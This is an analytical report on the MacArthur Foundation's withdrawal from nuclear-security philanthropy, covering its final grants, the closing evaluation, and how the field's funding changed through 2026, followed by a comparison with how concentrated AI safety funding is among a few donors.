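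Some of the successes have also not lasted. The United States left the Iran agreement after three years, and New START has since expired, but the Nunn-Lugar program's removal of uranium from Kazakhstan would be hard to reverse. If a change of government can undo half of the large successes, a donor needs more of them, or better ones, to justify the years of funding between them.

Opportunities for progress on arms control have mostly come when leaders in Washington wanted agreements, so a funder can have some idea of when to be ready. On that view, MacArthur's timing was unfortunate, because it paid for four years of damage control under Trump and then decided to leave just after voters had replaced him. In February 2021, the month MacArthur told grantees it was leaving, the United States and Russia extended New START for five years.

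The improvement did not last. In February 2022 Russia invaded Ukraine, and it later threatened to use nuclear weapons. Kalionzes and Schlater, looking back on 2022, called the Iran agreement "moribund." A donor who had stayed on after 2020 in the hope of another Nunn-Lugar Act would not have seen one by 2022.

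## 2021 to 2024: The final grants and the closing evaluation

When Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, MacArthur was partway through giving away its last $30 million for nuclear work. Yue (2022) had reported the first capstone grants in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that January. The foundation chose its final grantees in June and expected every project to finish by mid-2024, according to Kalionzes and Schlater (2023).

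The capstone gave away $10 million a year, compared with roughly $17.5 million a year under the Big Bet. It was supposed to leave a stronger field behind, whereas the Big Bet had aimed at national policies and an international agreement. The MacArthur Foundation reasoned that a field with a wider range of people and ideas would do better in policy debates and in raising money, and that this would eventually reduce nuclear risk.

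### Where the last $30 million went

MacArthur divided most of the money into four parts, which it called pillars.

| Part | Aim | Grants | Grantees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cultivate | Bring in new people and organizations | $5.5 million | 13 |
| Innovate | Challenge deterrence theory | $4.3 million | 5 |
| Lead | Limit the security risks of expanding nuclear power as a response to climate change | $3.1 million | 5 |
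| Preserve | Give anchor organizations flexible support | $12.8 million | 10 |

The MacArthur Foundation spent about $4 million more on other grants, including $2.6 million in parting grants to organizations it had supported under its earlier strategy.

Half of the money in the four parts went to ten anchor organizations, the established groups that much of the field relies on. The first six were the *Bulletin*, the Carnegie Endowment, the Nuclear Threat Initiative, the Stimson Center, the Middlebury Institute and Harvard's Managing the Atom project. In 2022 the MacArthur Foundation added the Arms Control Association, the International Crisis Group, Princeton's Program on Science and Global Security, and N Square. N Square, which aimed to change how the field worked, was an odd choice for a program called Preserve. John Tierney's Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation was not among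 the ten.

Some anchor grantees received more per year in their final grants than they had before. The MacArthur Foundation's *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, a record of its grants to the magazine, lists a final grant of $1.5 million over three years and three months, or about $460,000 a year, up from $350,000 a year under the previous grant. The foundation's *Harvard University, Belfer Center for Science and International Affairs* shows a rise from about $900,000 a year to $1.4 million, with nearly all of the increase going to one new research project. Harvard's flexible support rose only from $335,000 a year to about $364,000. The larger grants gave both organizations more money while they looked for other donors, but also meant a bigger drop in funding when the payments ended.

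A few grantees tried to make the money outlast the program. One used its multi-year award to get matching funds from an individual donor, the MacArthur Foundation reported in 2021, and another proposed to put its final award into an endowment for a nuclear policy fellowship. Ford's endowment for Harvard's center was a good precedent for that proposal.

### A network to rethink deterrence

Deterrence theory holds that a country can prevent an attack by threatening a response so terrible that no enemy would risk it. On its program page, the foundation said it wanted research that would lead to "challenging and ultimately replacing" this theory as the main way of thinking about nuclear strategy. It gave $2.8 million, about two-thirds of the money for this part of its grantmaking, to a Harvard-led Research Network on Rethinking Nuclear Deterrence.

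The network began work in May 2022 with more than ten universities and research centers. The Belfer Center's *The Role of Nuclear Weapons in the 21st Century* (2022) lists two questions for the network: how to keep deterrence from failing, and what could replace it. The first question is about making the existing system safer rather than replacing it.

Francesca Giovannini, who led the network, wanted its working groups to mix people who believe in deterrence with people who do not, as she explained in a published conversation with MacArthur's Angela Schlater. Disarmament advocates would have to think about reducing the risk of nuclear use, and supporters of deterrence would have to consider alternatives. This is a sounder way to do research than committing everyone to a conclusion in advance, but it made the network less likely to produce the replacement theory that MacArthur had asked for.

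### How the evaluators scored the grants

MacArthur again used ORS Impact, the firm that had evaluated the Big Bet, and published the firm's closing evaluation in November 2024. The evaluation draws on 62 interviews with 68 people over 20 months. Thirty-two interviews were with grantees and 30 were with outsiders, such as nuclear experts and other funders. This was a better balance than in 2020, when more than two-thirds were with grantees and congressional fellows. The evaluators also read grant reports and counted publications and events on subjects such as alternatives to deterrence.

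The evaluators rated each part of the capstone on a four-point scale: no progress, some progress, mixed progress and good progress. "Mixed" ranks above "some," which is not obvious from the words. The scale had no rating for things getting worse, a strange omission for a firm that had explained in 2020 how useful work can go on while conditions decline. The evaluators listed setbacks separately, as "challenges" under each part.

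One of the evaluators' two main questions was which results would last. *Remaining Hopeful Amid Global Security Challenges* (Schlater, 2024) confirms that MacArthur sent its final payments at the end of 2023. The interviews ended seven months later, while many grantees were still spending the money, so the evaluators could collect predictions about life without MacArthur but very few firsthand accounts of it.

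### New people, new ideas and nuclear power

The evaluators found "mixed progress" on Cultivate, the part for new people and organizations. They counted 63 policies and practices on diversity, equity and inclusion among its grantees, 33 of which had started during the capstone. Grantees also told them about participants in their programs who went on to speak at events, publish articles or find jobs in the field. These anecdotes don't show how many participants did well.

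The departures of women and people of color who had only recently joined the field were more worrying. A few grantees blamed poor working conditions as well as the shortage of money. The evaluation's executive summary doesn't give the number of people who left or joined. Counting how many newcomers still worked in the field after two years would have been more useful than counting policies, because an organization can adopt an excellent inclusion policy and still not renew a new analyst's contract.

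The evaluators also asked grantees to place the field on a five-stage scale of progress on diversity, from "aware" to "sustainable." Thirty of the 38 answers were in the lowest three stages. The findings do not test MacArthur's theory that a more diverse field would raise more money. The evaluators also noted a growing pushback against diversity efforts.

MacArthur had been trying to bring new people into the field since 1984. Heather Williams, who runs a nuclear program at the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington, told the foundation that it had led in supporting early-career researchers who were committed to the field but "didn't see a professional way forward." Through the capstone, the foundation was encouraging another generation to enter a field that would soon have less money to employ them.

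The evaluators saw "some progress" in the work on deterrence. Grantees had built a more varied network of scholars and started a new organization, but much of the research was unfinished, and two years was a short time to produce it. Grantees and experts agreed that deterrence theory had not fundamentally changed. Some officials and members of the public seemed more interested in the subject. The evaluators attributed this partly to the worsening international climate, as the network had started less than three months after the invasion of Ukraine. Meanwhile, opinions about deterrence had grown more polarized, and the United States was moving away from arms control and towards a nuclear buildup.

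The evaluators also rated the work on nuclear power and climate as having made "some progress." Grantees learned more about what people in nuclear energy and nuclear security wanted, but the two groups still distrusted each other. Energy specialists tended to think the benefits of new reactors outweighed the danger of spreading weapons technology, while security specialists were much more cautious. MacArthur had hoped that the United States would export enough reactors to set the world's safety and security standards, instead of leaving that to Russia and China, but the evaluators found that the country was far from doing so. They also found that many environmental funders still opposed nuclear power.

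Interviewees did see growing acceptance of nuclear power, especially after the invasion. This probably doesn't count as progress for these grants, which were meant to limit the security risks of nuclear expansion. If countries build more reactors before they agree on better rules, those risks increase.

### What "good progress" meant for the anchors

Preserve, the support for anchor organizations, was the only part rated "good progress." All ten grantees had taken steps to raise money, and "nearly half" (presumably four) had secured some replacement funding. Most still worried about whether they could sustain "business as usual." A couple thought their organization or the whole field was in crisis, and a couple felt confident.

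MacArthur's goals help explain how these results earned the highest rating. It wanted the anchors to become more financially sustainable and to replace its grants over the long term. It also wanted to keep good relations with them while it withdrew. Grantees described the flexible, multi-year support as invaluable, so MacArthur achieved the second goal, but they may still have been unable to pay their staff the following year. The foundation's program page had set the even easier target of supporting core organizations "as they seek alternative sources of funding," which MacArthur could meet simply by making the grants.

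The evaluators judged the financial goal mainly by whether organizations had tried to raise money and whether they had found any. The executive summary gives no amounts. If a group had received $400,000 a year from MacArthur and found a new donor who gave $50,000, for example, it would count as having secured replacement funding but would still have to cut $350,000 or find it elsewhere.

It also doesn't separate money that was new to the field from money that moved within it. If Harvard won a grant that another foundation would otherwise have given to Princeton, Harvard would have replaced some of its MacArthur funding, but the field would have no more money than before. MacArthur's staff did talk to other donors about the gaps they were leaving. Inside Philanthropy's *MacArthur’s Big Bets Are Winding Down* reported that such conversations had already produced new support in criminal justice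 and climate, but gave no example from nuclear policy.

The MacArthur Foundation says on its web page about the evaluation that "many" of these organizations made progress on securing new funding. That is fair only if "many" includes groups that had looked for money without finding it. The evaluators warned that losing MacArthur's grants would affect the livelihood of every organization left in the field.

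The rating is reasonable as a judgment of how MacArthur treated its anchors. The anchors had three years' notice and money they could spend on a fundraiser or a financial plan, which is more than the *Bulletin* had when W. Alton Jones closed in 2001. To learn whether the anchors had become sustainable, the evaluators would have needed to compare the anchors' income, staff and savings before the exit with the same figures at least a year after the last payment. MacArthur could have paid for that study in 2025, but by then its nuclear program had closed.

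### The verdict on the field

The evaluators then used the Strong Field Framework to assess the nuclear field as a whole. The field's one clear strength was its vast knowledge base.

The evaluators concluded that the field lacked a shared identity. Most anchor organizations worked individually and focused on arms control and disarmament, while small, newer groups cared more about climate change and diversity. How serious this looks depends on how the field is defined. The Bridgespan Group advised assessors to define a field as narrowly as possible to see what its members agreed on, and gave foster care as an example of a field too broad to assess well. A study of arms control groups alone would probably have found more common purpose.

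MacArthur may also have contributed to the division. Its capstone grants paid the anchors to continue their existing work and paid mostly different organizations to work on diversity and climate. MacArthur encouraged some grantees to collaborate but did not require the two sides to agree on the field's purpose.

Another weakness was that leadership had changed so little over the decades. Someone who received a fellowship at 28 in 1985 would have been 67 in 2024, so some of the leaders whose long careers left little room for others may have been the newcomers MacArthur funded in its first years.

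The evaluators also counted the lack of public support as a weakness, and Kennette Benedict agreed. In a November 2024 interview with the MacArthur Foundation, she described a "democratic deficit" on nuclear danger and recalled that progress had come when more people took part, as in the movement against nuclear testing in the 1950s and the Nuclear Freeze campaign of the 1980s. The Nunn-Lugar Act was progress without such broad participation, but the senators behind it were looking for advice, which the White House mostly did not seek after 2016.

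On funding, the verdict was simply that there would be far less of it.

### Old systems and new ones

The evaluators used a second framework, the Two Loops model, to describe where the field was heading. The model comes from the Berkana Institute, which studies social change. Simon Fraser University's *Two Loop Model* explains it as two curves. The upper curve shows an existing system rise, peak and decline. Some people try to keep the system healthy for as long as possible. When it can no longer recover, they provide "hospice care" that limits the damage and preserves what people in it have learned.

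The lower curve represents a new system that starts while the old one is declining. People leave the old system to try something different, usually alone and with little notice. If they stay isolated, they will probably fail. Wheatley and Frieze's *Lifecycle of Emergence* sets out four ways to help them: name the pioneers, connect them, give them chances to learn from one another, and publicize their work. If the new system succeeds, people and money gradually move to it from the old one.

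In the nuclear field, the evaluators thought that some foundations of the old system were in transition or even decline, while new parts had "not yet been fully launched." The capstone fits the model quite well because its Preserve part helped maintain the old system, while the other three parts supported possible beginnings of a new one.

The weakness was that the same departing donor was paying for both the old system and the new one. According to the model, an old system can pass resources to a new one during the transition, but the anchors were short of money themselves. If recent entrants were leaving first, the new system was also losing people before it had properly formed.

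The model helps describe this problem, but it can't show that the field had to decline. NewStories' *Two Loops*, by one of the model's creators, calls it a map for thinking, not a theory of change. The model gives evaluators no way to measure how far along a curve a field has moved. It also makes decline look like a natural stage of life, when part of this decline happened because the largest funder had stopped paying. An assessor who met the same organizations in 2016, when MacArthur's funding was increasing, might have drawn the curve differently.

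### What the staff learned about leaving

MacArthur's staff drew three lessons from closing the program. A foundation should make a concrete plan for ending a program when it starts one, and communicate that plan clearly. It should give people who do the work a deeper role in shaping its strategy. And the foundations that remain in a field should keep coordinating and pursue common objectives.

MacArthur had not followed the first lesson. The nuclear program had a time limit from the beginning, but the foundation did not plan its exit until late 2020. If it had designed the exit in 2015, it could have spent five years helping grantees find other donors, instead of three years when they already knew the money was ending.

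Benedict (2003), in *Creating, Changing, and Closing Areas of Philanthropic Activity*, had already advised MacArthur to consider the consequences of leaving a field while it was still deciding whether to enter. Benedict, who then ran the peace and security program, also wrote that a new program needs enough interested board members to sustain it for a number of years. According to Joan Rohlfing, the nuclear program no longer had that support in 2020.

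The second lesson reflected a problem from the Big Bet, when several grantees learned the strategy's goals only after they had received their money. The third, about coordination, was for others to apply, since MacArthur was leaving the field. Many interviewees also urged the remaining funders to plan together for the long term and find new donors, and some said MacArthur's absence might finally push organizations to collaborate.

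## 2022 to 2026: The nuclear field without MacArthur

In June 2022, when MacArthur still had 18 months of payments to make, Alexandra Toma estimated how much money the field would lose. She directed the Peace and Security Funders Group, an association of foundations that keeps the fullest database of grants in this area. The Patient Philanthropy Fund, which invests donations for use years or centuries later, paid $2,000 for the analysis. It wanted to learn what happens when a major funder leaves an important field, according to Founders Pledge's *Explaining a small PPF grant on nuclear security*.

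Toma put private funding for nuclear work at about $47 million a year, including about $15 million from MacArthur. Longview Philanthropy, which funds work on risks to humanity's future, had started a nuclear program in December 2021, and Toma expected it to give about $10 million a year. Total funding would therefore fall by about $5 million a year, to about $42 million. The drop would begin after 2023, because MacArthur's final grants would cover the difference until then.

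### How large the gap was

Founders Pledge, which advises entrepreneurs on their giving, had made its own rough estimate of a shortfall of more than $7 million. MacArthur's grants under the Big Bet averaged roughly $17.5 million a year, and subtracting Longview's $10 million leaves $7.5 million. The two estimates may therefore differ only in how they averaged MacArthur's grants.

Both relied on Longview's money, which was much less certain than it looked. According to *New Nuclear Security Grantmaking Programme at Longview Philanthropy*, the program's leaders would make grants "potentially totalling up to $10 million initially," with no yearly figure. In December 2022 Longview added that the amount was still to be determined, because it was looking for new funders. The gap in Toma's calculation would be nearly $12 million a year if Longview gave $10 million over three years, and the full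 $15 million if it gave nothing.

Toma also warned that the totals were misleading, since MacArthur had supported several organizations that had few other large donors. A new funder could match MacArthur's total giving without funding any of those groups. Longview's first grant, for $1.6 million, went to the Council on Strategic Risks, mainly for work on policies that make a conflict less likely to escalate into nuclear war.

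### A third of the field or half of it

MacArthur provided about 32 percent of the field's private money, according to Toma's figures. Others put the share at 45 percent or spoke of funding falling by half. Longview's announcement quotes two of the higher estimates, and the table shows what each implies about MacArthur's giving.

| Estimate | Whole field | MacArthur's part | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
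| Toma, typical year | $47 million | $15 million | 32% |
| Peace and Security Funding Index, 2018 | $51.9 million | about $28 million | 54% |
| ORS Impact | $81 million | about $36 million | 45% |

The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Nuclear weapons are an ever present danger* gives an even higher share, nearly 60 percent in a single year.

Much of the disagreement is about how much MacArthur gave. Its grants averaged $17.5 million a year, so the $28 million figure must come from an unusually large year, and the $36 million figure may cover more than one year. Foundations often record the full amount of a three-year grant in the year they approve it, so a share based on an unusually large year exaggerates how much of grantees' income came from MacArthur at the time.

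The size of the field is uncertain too. The Manifold forecasting question *What will be the level of philanthropic funding for nuclear issues* reproduces yearly totals from the funders group's database. These rose from $45.9 million in 2016 to $83.7 million in 2018, then fell to $27.2 million in 2021. The 2018 total is $32 million higher than the figure in the same group's index, perhaps because foundations reported more grants later or because the two counts use different definitions of nuclear work. If the higher total is right, MacArthur's $28 million was a third of the field's money that year instead of more than half.

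These totals average $57 million a year from 2016 to 2020. MacArthur's $17.5 million is 31 percent of that, very close to Toma's share. So a third is the best estimate for a typical year, although MacArthur probably provided half in some years.

The database totals also fell by two-thirds between 2018 and 2021, before MacArthur had left. Even a drop in its grants from $28 million to zero would explain only half of that fall. The rest may shrink as foundations file late reports, because the figures were copied in 2022. But the Arms Control Association's *Who Will Lead the Effort to Reduce the Nuclear Threat?* (2025) confirms that many foundations had cut their support or left the field over the years, so the group of funders was already shrinking when MacArthur, its largest member, left.

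### What the other funders gave

There seem to be no comparable totals for 2024 or 2025, so checking Toma's forecast means piecing together the records of individual funders.

Longview's figures are incomplete. Its American arm paid $1.35 million in grants for all causes in one year, apparently 2024, according to tax data on Siviq, a website about nonprofit finances. Its British arm may have paid more. Longview hired an experienced grantmaker, Carl Robichaud, who had run Carnegie Corporation's nuclear program until August 2021. Open Philanthropy's *Longview Philanthropy — Nuclear Security Grantmaking* records a grant of $500,000 over two years to support Robichaud's work there.

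Founders Pledge's fund for global catastrophic risks gave $1.68 million to ten projects in 2025, according to the organization's *2025 Impact Report*. Three of the grants, totaling about $690,000, were mainly about nuclear weapons. One paid for research on how to end a nuclear war after it has started, and another for talks among American, Russian and Chinese experts. Donors gave the fund $8.25 million that year, and most of it was still unspent in December, so its nuclear grants could grow. But the money also has to cover artificial intelligence and engineered pandemics.

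MacArthur's exit left Carnegie Corporation of New York as the largest private funder. Its *$3.2 Million in Grants to Reduce Nuclear Dangers Awarded* (2025) announced grants to seven organizations for work on new technologies and nuclear risk. Three months later, its *$8.2 Million in Grants to Reduce Nuclear Dangers Awarded* (2026) listed 20 more recipients. Carnegie has given about $180 million for nuclear work since 1983, or roughly $4 million a year, so $11.4 million in two announcements looks like an increase, though its size depends on how many years the grants are meant to last.

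### The consortium

In April 2025 Carnegie's president, Louise Richardson, announced the Consortium to Reduce Nuclear Dangers, which joined Carnegie with Longview, Founders Pledge, the peace foundation PAX sapiens and an anonymous donor. The consortium offered up to $10.2 million over two years, including up to $4 million from Carnegie, according to Carnegie Corporation of New York's *New Philanthropic Consortium to Reduce Nuclear Dangers Announced* (2025). Open Nuclear Network's *PAX sapiens joins new philanthropic consortium to reduce nuclear risks* explains that each member decides which applications to fund, and that proposals with more than one backer can get matching funds.

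Robichaud told Axios that people might look back on the moment "as a time that this field was revitalized" (*Carnegie consortium commits $10.2 million to decipher nuke risks*).

The consortium's $5.1 million a year did not fill the gap Toma predicted, although the two amounts are almost the same. Carnegie had been funding the field for four decades, and Toma had already counted Longview's money when estimating the shortfall.

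In January 2026 the members chose 12 projects from nearly 500 applications, for grants totaling $5.44 million. Carnegie Corporation of New York's *Consortium to Reduce Nuclear Dangers Announces First Round of Grant Awards* (2026) lists the projects. Three are about nuclear weapons in space and three are mainly about China. The University of Wisconsin–Madison received $491,000 to model the effects of a nuclear war, and New America, a Washington think tank, received $650,000 to study whether deterrence can be restored after it fails.

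Eight of the 12 projects are also among the 20 grants Carnegie announced the same day. Both announcements count Carnegie's share of those eight, about $3 million, so together they came to $10.7 million rather than $13.6 million.

The overlap also limits how much Longview could have given. Carnegie paid 55 percent of the first round, so all the other funders together gave less than $2.5 million. Longview supported ten of the projects, each with at least one other funder besides Carnegie, so it must have given less than $2.4 million. Adding its first grant in 2022 brings the total to less than $4 million. Longview may have made other nuclear grants, but nothing in these records suggests $10 million a year. Toma was probably right that the field would lose money after 2023 but underestimated how much.

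The consortium opened a second round in April 2026, after the Global Challenges Foundation in Sweden joined. It expected to announce its decisions in late fall or winter, and apparently had not done so by early December.

### Project grants in place of flexible money

The new money also came with more conditions. MacArthur had let its ten anchor organizations spend $12.8 million as they chose, but the consortium funds defined projects. In its first round, applicants could ask for up to $750,000 over two years. Carnegie Corporation of New York allowed them to spend 15 percent on overhead, the general costs of running an organization, and Longview normally allowed 10 percent.

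The average award was about $453,000. Over two years, a 15 percent overhead allowance on that amount provides at most $34,000 a year for rent, accounting and fundraising. The Arms Control Association had received $400,000 a year from MacArthur. To replace that through overhead alone, it would need almost $2.7 million a year in project grants, far more than its whole budget.

That comparison makes project grants look worse than they are, because project grants also pay the salaries of the people who do the projects. But they leave those people less free to do other work. An analyst paid to study weapons in orbit has less time for a Senate aide who calls about something else, and answering such calls was a large part of what MacArthur's grantees did well.

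The funders have good reason to prefer projects, since MacArthur's evaluators had trouble seeing how its grants fitted together. Carnegie Corporation of New York takes a stricter approach in its *Second Call for Proposals* (2026), giving applicants 150 words to explain what will change because of their project and how that will reduce nuclear risk. Applicants must also name the people they hope to influence. Carnegie considers general capacity-building without a defined path to lower risk "unlikely to be competitive."

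This requirement resembles the test that MacArthur's program failed in 2020, but it applies to each grant rather than to a whole strategy. It suits a wargame or a method for detecting warheads in orbit much better than it suits long preparation. No applicant in 1973 could have described how Ford's first grant to Harvard would lead to the Nunn-Lugar Act.

The consortium still leaves some room for work of this kind. One of its three areas is institutional capacity and expert talent, and it now offers grants of up to $1 million over three years. Longview Philanthropy's Nuclear Weapons Policy Fund supports research that puts proposals "on the shelf for when political windows open," much as foundations did in the 1980s.

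Outside the consortium, Carnegie Corporation of New York also funds broader work. Its January grants included $320,000 for the Scoville fellowship and $800,000 for research and training at Princeton. Harvard received $600,000, which even if spent in one year would be less than half of the $1.4 million a year in MacArthur's final grant.

### What nearly 500 applications mean

Only about one application in 40 succeeded. The Global Challenges Foundation's *Call for proposals to reduce nuclear risks* (2026) puts the number of applications at more than 500, which barely changes the success rate. Carnegie took the number of applications as a sign of "significant interest in novel work."

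The applications also give a rough idea of how much good work went unfunded. Longview Philanthropy reports that the first round awarded $5.4 million "from over $68M in promising proposals." That total almost certainly leaves out some applications, because otherwise the average request would be only about $140,000. If the promising proposals were about as large as the winning ones, there were about 150 of them, and the funders turned down more than nine in ten.

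So there were still people with ideas for reducing nuclear risk 18 months after MacArthur's last payments. Beyond that, the number of applications is hard to interpret. The call was open to organizations and researchers anywhere in the world, and applying took little effort compared with a possible $750,000. An organization that has just lost its main grant will apply to more funders than one with a full budget, so hardship can produce many applications as easily as growth can. There was also no earlier call of the same kind for comparison.

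It would be more useful to know how many applicants were new to the subject and how many could keep their staff if they were turned down. A field with 500 applicants and money for 12 projects may have plenty of ideas and still be losing the people who could carry them out.

### What happened to the organizations

Toma predicted with very high confidence that the exit would cause "a massive, potentially irreversible, brain drain." MacArthur's closing evaluation found that some of the newest people in the field left before the money ran out. But nobody appears to have counted jobs across the field before and after the exit, so the prediction remains largely untested.

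The clearest structural change was a merger. Global Zero, which campaigns to abolish nuclear weapons, says it joined with its grassroots partner Beyond the Bomb in 2022. MacArthur's exit did not start the merger, although the timing makes it look that way. Beyond the Bomb dates the first serious talks to a few months into the pandemic, before MacArthur had decided to leave. The groups wanted to change how they campaigned, and Global Zero's *Consolidation and Redesign* describes a new structure with fewer departments and less hierarchy.

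Toma, who had closed an organization and knew how hard it was, thought more mergers and some closures might be healthy. In Toma's view, funders sometimes keep an organization on "philanthropic life-support" for years out of habit or friendship, giving it enough to survive but too little to do much. MacArthur's exit might have helped the field if the weakest groups had closed and their donors had moved the money to better ones, but there is little sign that this happened on any scale.

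The large organizations kept working. The Nuclear Threat Initiative and its partners brought together former senior officials from both American parties, who spent nearly a year on a strategy to stop more countries from acquiring nuclear weapons. The group published the strategy in September 2025 and, according to NTI (2026), then briefed senators, congressional staff, and officials at NATO and the European Union. NTI has clearly kept its contacts if it can arrange such meetings, but the briefings are not evidence that anyone changed a policy.

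Smaller groups also survived, but with more effort. The Arms Control Association was still publishing, briefing and hiring in 2025, and had begun asking members to include it in their wills. Prospect Hill Foundation's *2023 Grants* lists $75,000 to the association for arms control strategy work and $50,000 for "Securing Institutional Future," together less than a third of what MacArthur had given it each year. Prospect Hill also gave $55,000 to John Tierney's Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, which had lost $335,000 a year.

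Larger grants went to larger organizations. In 2023 Carnegie Corporation of New York gave $1.3 million to the Nuclear Threat Initiative and $550,000 to the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*. These grants may have renewed earlier support, in which case they did not replace any of MacArthur's money.

From 2025 the effects of the exit became even harder to isolate, because the federal government was cutting grants and staff too. In April the Arms Control Association wrote that the Trump administration was withdrawing grants from outside researchers and planned to merge the State Department's two bureaus for arms control and nonproliferation. *Trump, Laureates Agree* (Liang, Kuramitsu and colleagues, 2025) reported that the department laid off roughly 1,350 people in July. Only some of them can have worked on nuclear policy, but officials who lose their jobs look for work at the same think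 tanks and universities, and MacArthur's strategy of quietly informing officials works less well when there are fewer of them.

The White House's 2026 budget plan would have added $5.5 billion for nuclear weapons activities at the Energy Department's nuclear agency and cut about $185 million from the agency's nonproliferation work, according to ExchangeMonitor's *Morning Briefing* (2025). That cut is more than four times the $42 million a year that Toma expected private donors to provide, so no likely increase in philanthropy could make up for it.

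### The end of New START and record spending

Supporters of arms control had expected for years that New START would end in February 2026. Toma had written in 2022 that there was "no prospect for a follow-on treaty," given the war in Ukraine. The Arms Control Association asked for a more modest interim deal, under which the United States and Russia would keep to the old limits while they negotiated. It encouraged members of Congress to introduce a resolution in favor of talks, and members of both chambers did.

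The effort failed. According to the Arms Control Association, the United States and Russia now have no legally binding limits on their arsenals for the first time in decades, and they are not negotiating new ones.

Spending on nuclear weapons rose over the same period. ICAN's *Wasted* (2023) estimates that the nine nuclear-armed states spent $82.9 billion on their arsenals in 2022. ExchangeMonitor's *U.S., other powers increased spending on nuclear weapons in 2025* (2026) reports a record $118.8 billion for 2025, including $69.2 billion in the United States. The total rose 43 percent in three years, before adjusting for inflation. American spending grew by $12.4 billion in 2025, about 300 times what Toma expected private donors to give to the whole nuclear field in a year.

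The dates don't support linking these events to MacArthur's departure. Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, when MacArthur was still making grants. The United States and Russia set New START's expiry date when they extended the treaty in 2021, and their relations had been poor for years by the time it ended. The United States also left three arms control agreements between 2018 and 2020, when MacArthur was the field's largest funder and was spending more on nuclear work than it ever had.

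Grantees also rarely reached the people who made the decisions. Vladimir Putin and Donald Trump could have agreed to keep the treaty's limits without advice from any think tank, and the idea of an interim deal was already available to them. Another $15 million a year would have paid for more people to explain that idea. Nothing in the record of 2017 to 2020 makes it likely that those people would have found an argument or an intermediary that worked, though they might have.

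For the same reason, the fact that nuclear risks have worsened doesn't prove that MacArthur was right to go. Its departure could have done damage that doesn't yet show in treaty counts or budgets. If Washington and Moscow decide to negotiate again in 2030, they will need people who know how to verify limits on warheads, and some of those people would have to be in training now. Founders Pledge estimates that unofficial talks involving the United States receive only $1 million to $4 million a year in total from philanthropy. Losing a few grants could end some of those talks years before either government realized it needed them.

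## 2022 to 2026: How AI safety's funders measure their own field

MacArthur gave its nuclear grantees three years' notice. Grantees of the FTX Future Fund, which funded AI safety work among other causes, learned in November 2022, with almost no warning, that their money might never arrive.

### The collapse of the FTX Future Fund

FTX was a cryptocurrency exchange whose founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, promoted himself as a great philanthropist. Its Future Fund started in early 2022 and planned to give away at least $100 million that year, and possibly up to $1 billion, according to a notice from a rival exchange, Binance (2022). When FTX failed in November, the fund's staff resigned together. Their open letter, quoted in Fortune's *Team behind Sam Bankman-Fried charity FTX Future Fund have quit* (2022), said there were "many committed grants that the Future Fund will be unable to honor."

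Nobody seems to have published a total for the FTX grants to AI safety that went unpaid, or a list of the donors who replaced that funding. Other funders expanded or started up afterwards. Manifund, a website where donors choose among public proposals, reports in its guide, the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), that the Survival and Flourishing Fund gave $33 million in 2023 and $41 million in 2024. Manifund and another fund for quick grants both began in 2023. Some of this money probably went to people who had lost FTX grants, but the totals don't show how much.

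The field as a whole kept growing. Leading machine learning conferences accepted about twice as many safety papers in 2023 as in 2022. But OpenAI released ChatGPT the same month FTX failed, and public interest in AI rose so quickly that it could have hidden considerable damage to individual groups.

The Future Fund had also existed for less than a year, so few organizations can have depended on it as nuclear groups depended on MacArthur. AI safety still had its main funder, Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving. The fund's collapse is therefore a poor guide to what would happen if Coefficient left.

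### Who pays in 2026

Coefficient Giving gets most of its money from Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, through their foundation, Good Ventures. *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) reports that Coefficient committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and field building in 2024 and $351 million in 2025. It expected to pass $1 billion in 2026. In August 2026 alone it committed $352 million, more than seven times what Alexandra Toma estimated private donors gave to the whole nuclear field in a typical year.

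The table combines Manifund's figures for the main funders. Many of the 2026 figures are plans or guesses.

| Funder | 2025 | Expected in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $409 million | $1 billion |
| OpenAI Foundation | $0 | $250 million |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60 million | $200 million |
| Macroscopic | $30 million | $100 million |
| Astralis Foundation | no figure | $100 million |
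| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35 million | $64 million |
| Seven smaller funders | $32 million | $138 million |
| Total | $566 million | $1.85 billion |

Coefficient's share was 72 percent in 2025. It falls to 54 percent in 2026, or 62 percent without the OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit that owns a large stake in OpenAI. The 62 percent figure better reflects the money available for work independent of AI companies.

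The 62 percent figure is probably too low, because Macroscopic's $100 million also covers animal welfare and other causes, and Longview has removed the page that gave its $200 million target. Moskovitz also funds grants through other channels, including $29 million of the Survival and Flourishing Fund's main 2026 round, while Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn pays for the other $34 million. If we count donors instead of organizations, Moskovitz and Tuna provide nearly two-thirds of the independent money, compared with the third or so of nuclear funding that MacArthur provided in a typical year.

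Coefficient's 2026 commitments include $160 million for the new alignment research organization Resolution, more than $70 million over two years for Redwood Research, and $68 million over three years for the forecasting group Epoch AI. Grantees will spend much of this after 2026, so, as with the nuclear figures, Coefficient's share of what the field spends in a year may differ from its share of what funders commit.

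Losing Coefficient would be a much larger shock than losing FTX was. If the other independent funders carried out their 2026 plans, they would still give about $600 million, slightly more than the whole field received in 2025. But Coefficient has been encouraging grantees to plan for bigger budgets, higher salaries and more computing power, and an organization that had tripled its staff could not easily return to its old size.

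Replacing a funder also takes people who can judge proposals. *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, a recruiting appeal by Coefficient staff in May 2026, describes dozens of philanthropists hoping to spend tens of billions of dollars over several years, with very few people to advise them. One reader objected that five well-known organizations could each use another $10 million immediately. In reply, the staff acknowledged that some grantees want a wider range of funders but find money from other sources scarcer.

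Some grantees already have several backers. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) lists five principal supporters of the research organization, including Coefficient. Having several supporters is reassuring only if no single one pays for most of the budget.

### Companies and governments

AI companies employ many safety researchers directly, but there seems to be no public total of that spending. Their grants to outsiders are easier to find. The OpenAI Foundation said in June 2026 that it was finalizing more than $130 million in grants for what it calls AI resilience, which also covers biological and computer security. Manifund reports that the foundation had not published a list of recipients by November. In October the chipmaker Nvidia promised computing power that it valued at $250 million over five years for safety and security research in Britain.

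Companies can also stop funding the field. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, created a fund of more than $10 million in 2023, but the fund announced no new grantees in 2026 and appears to be winding down.

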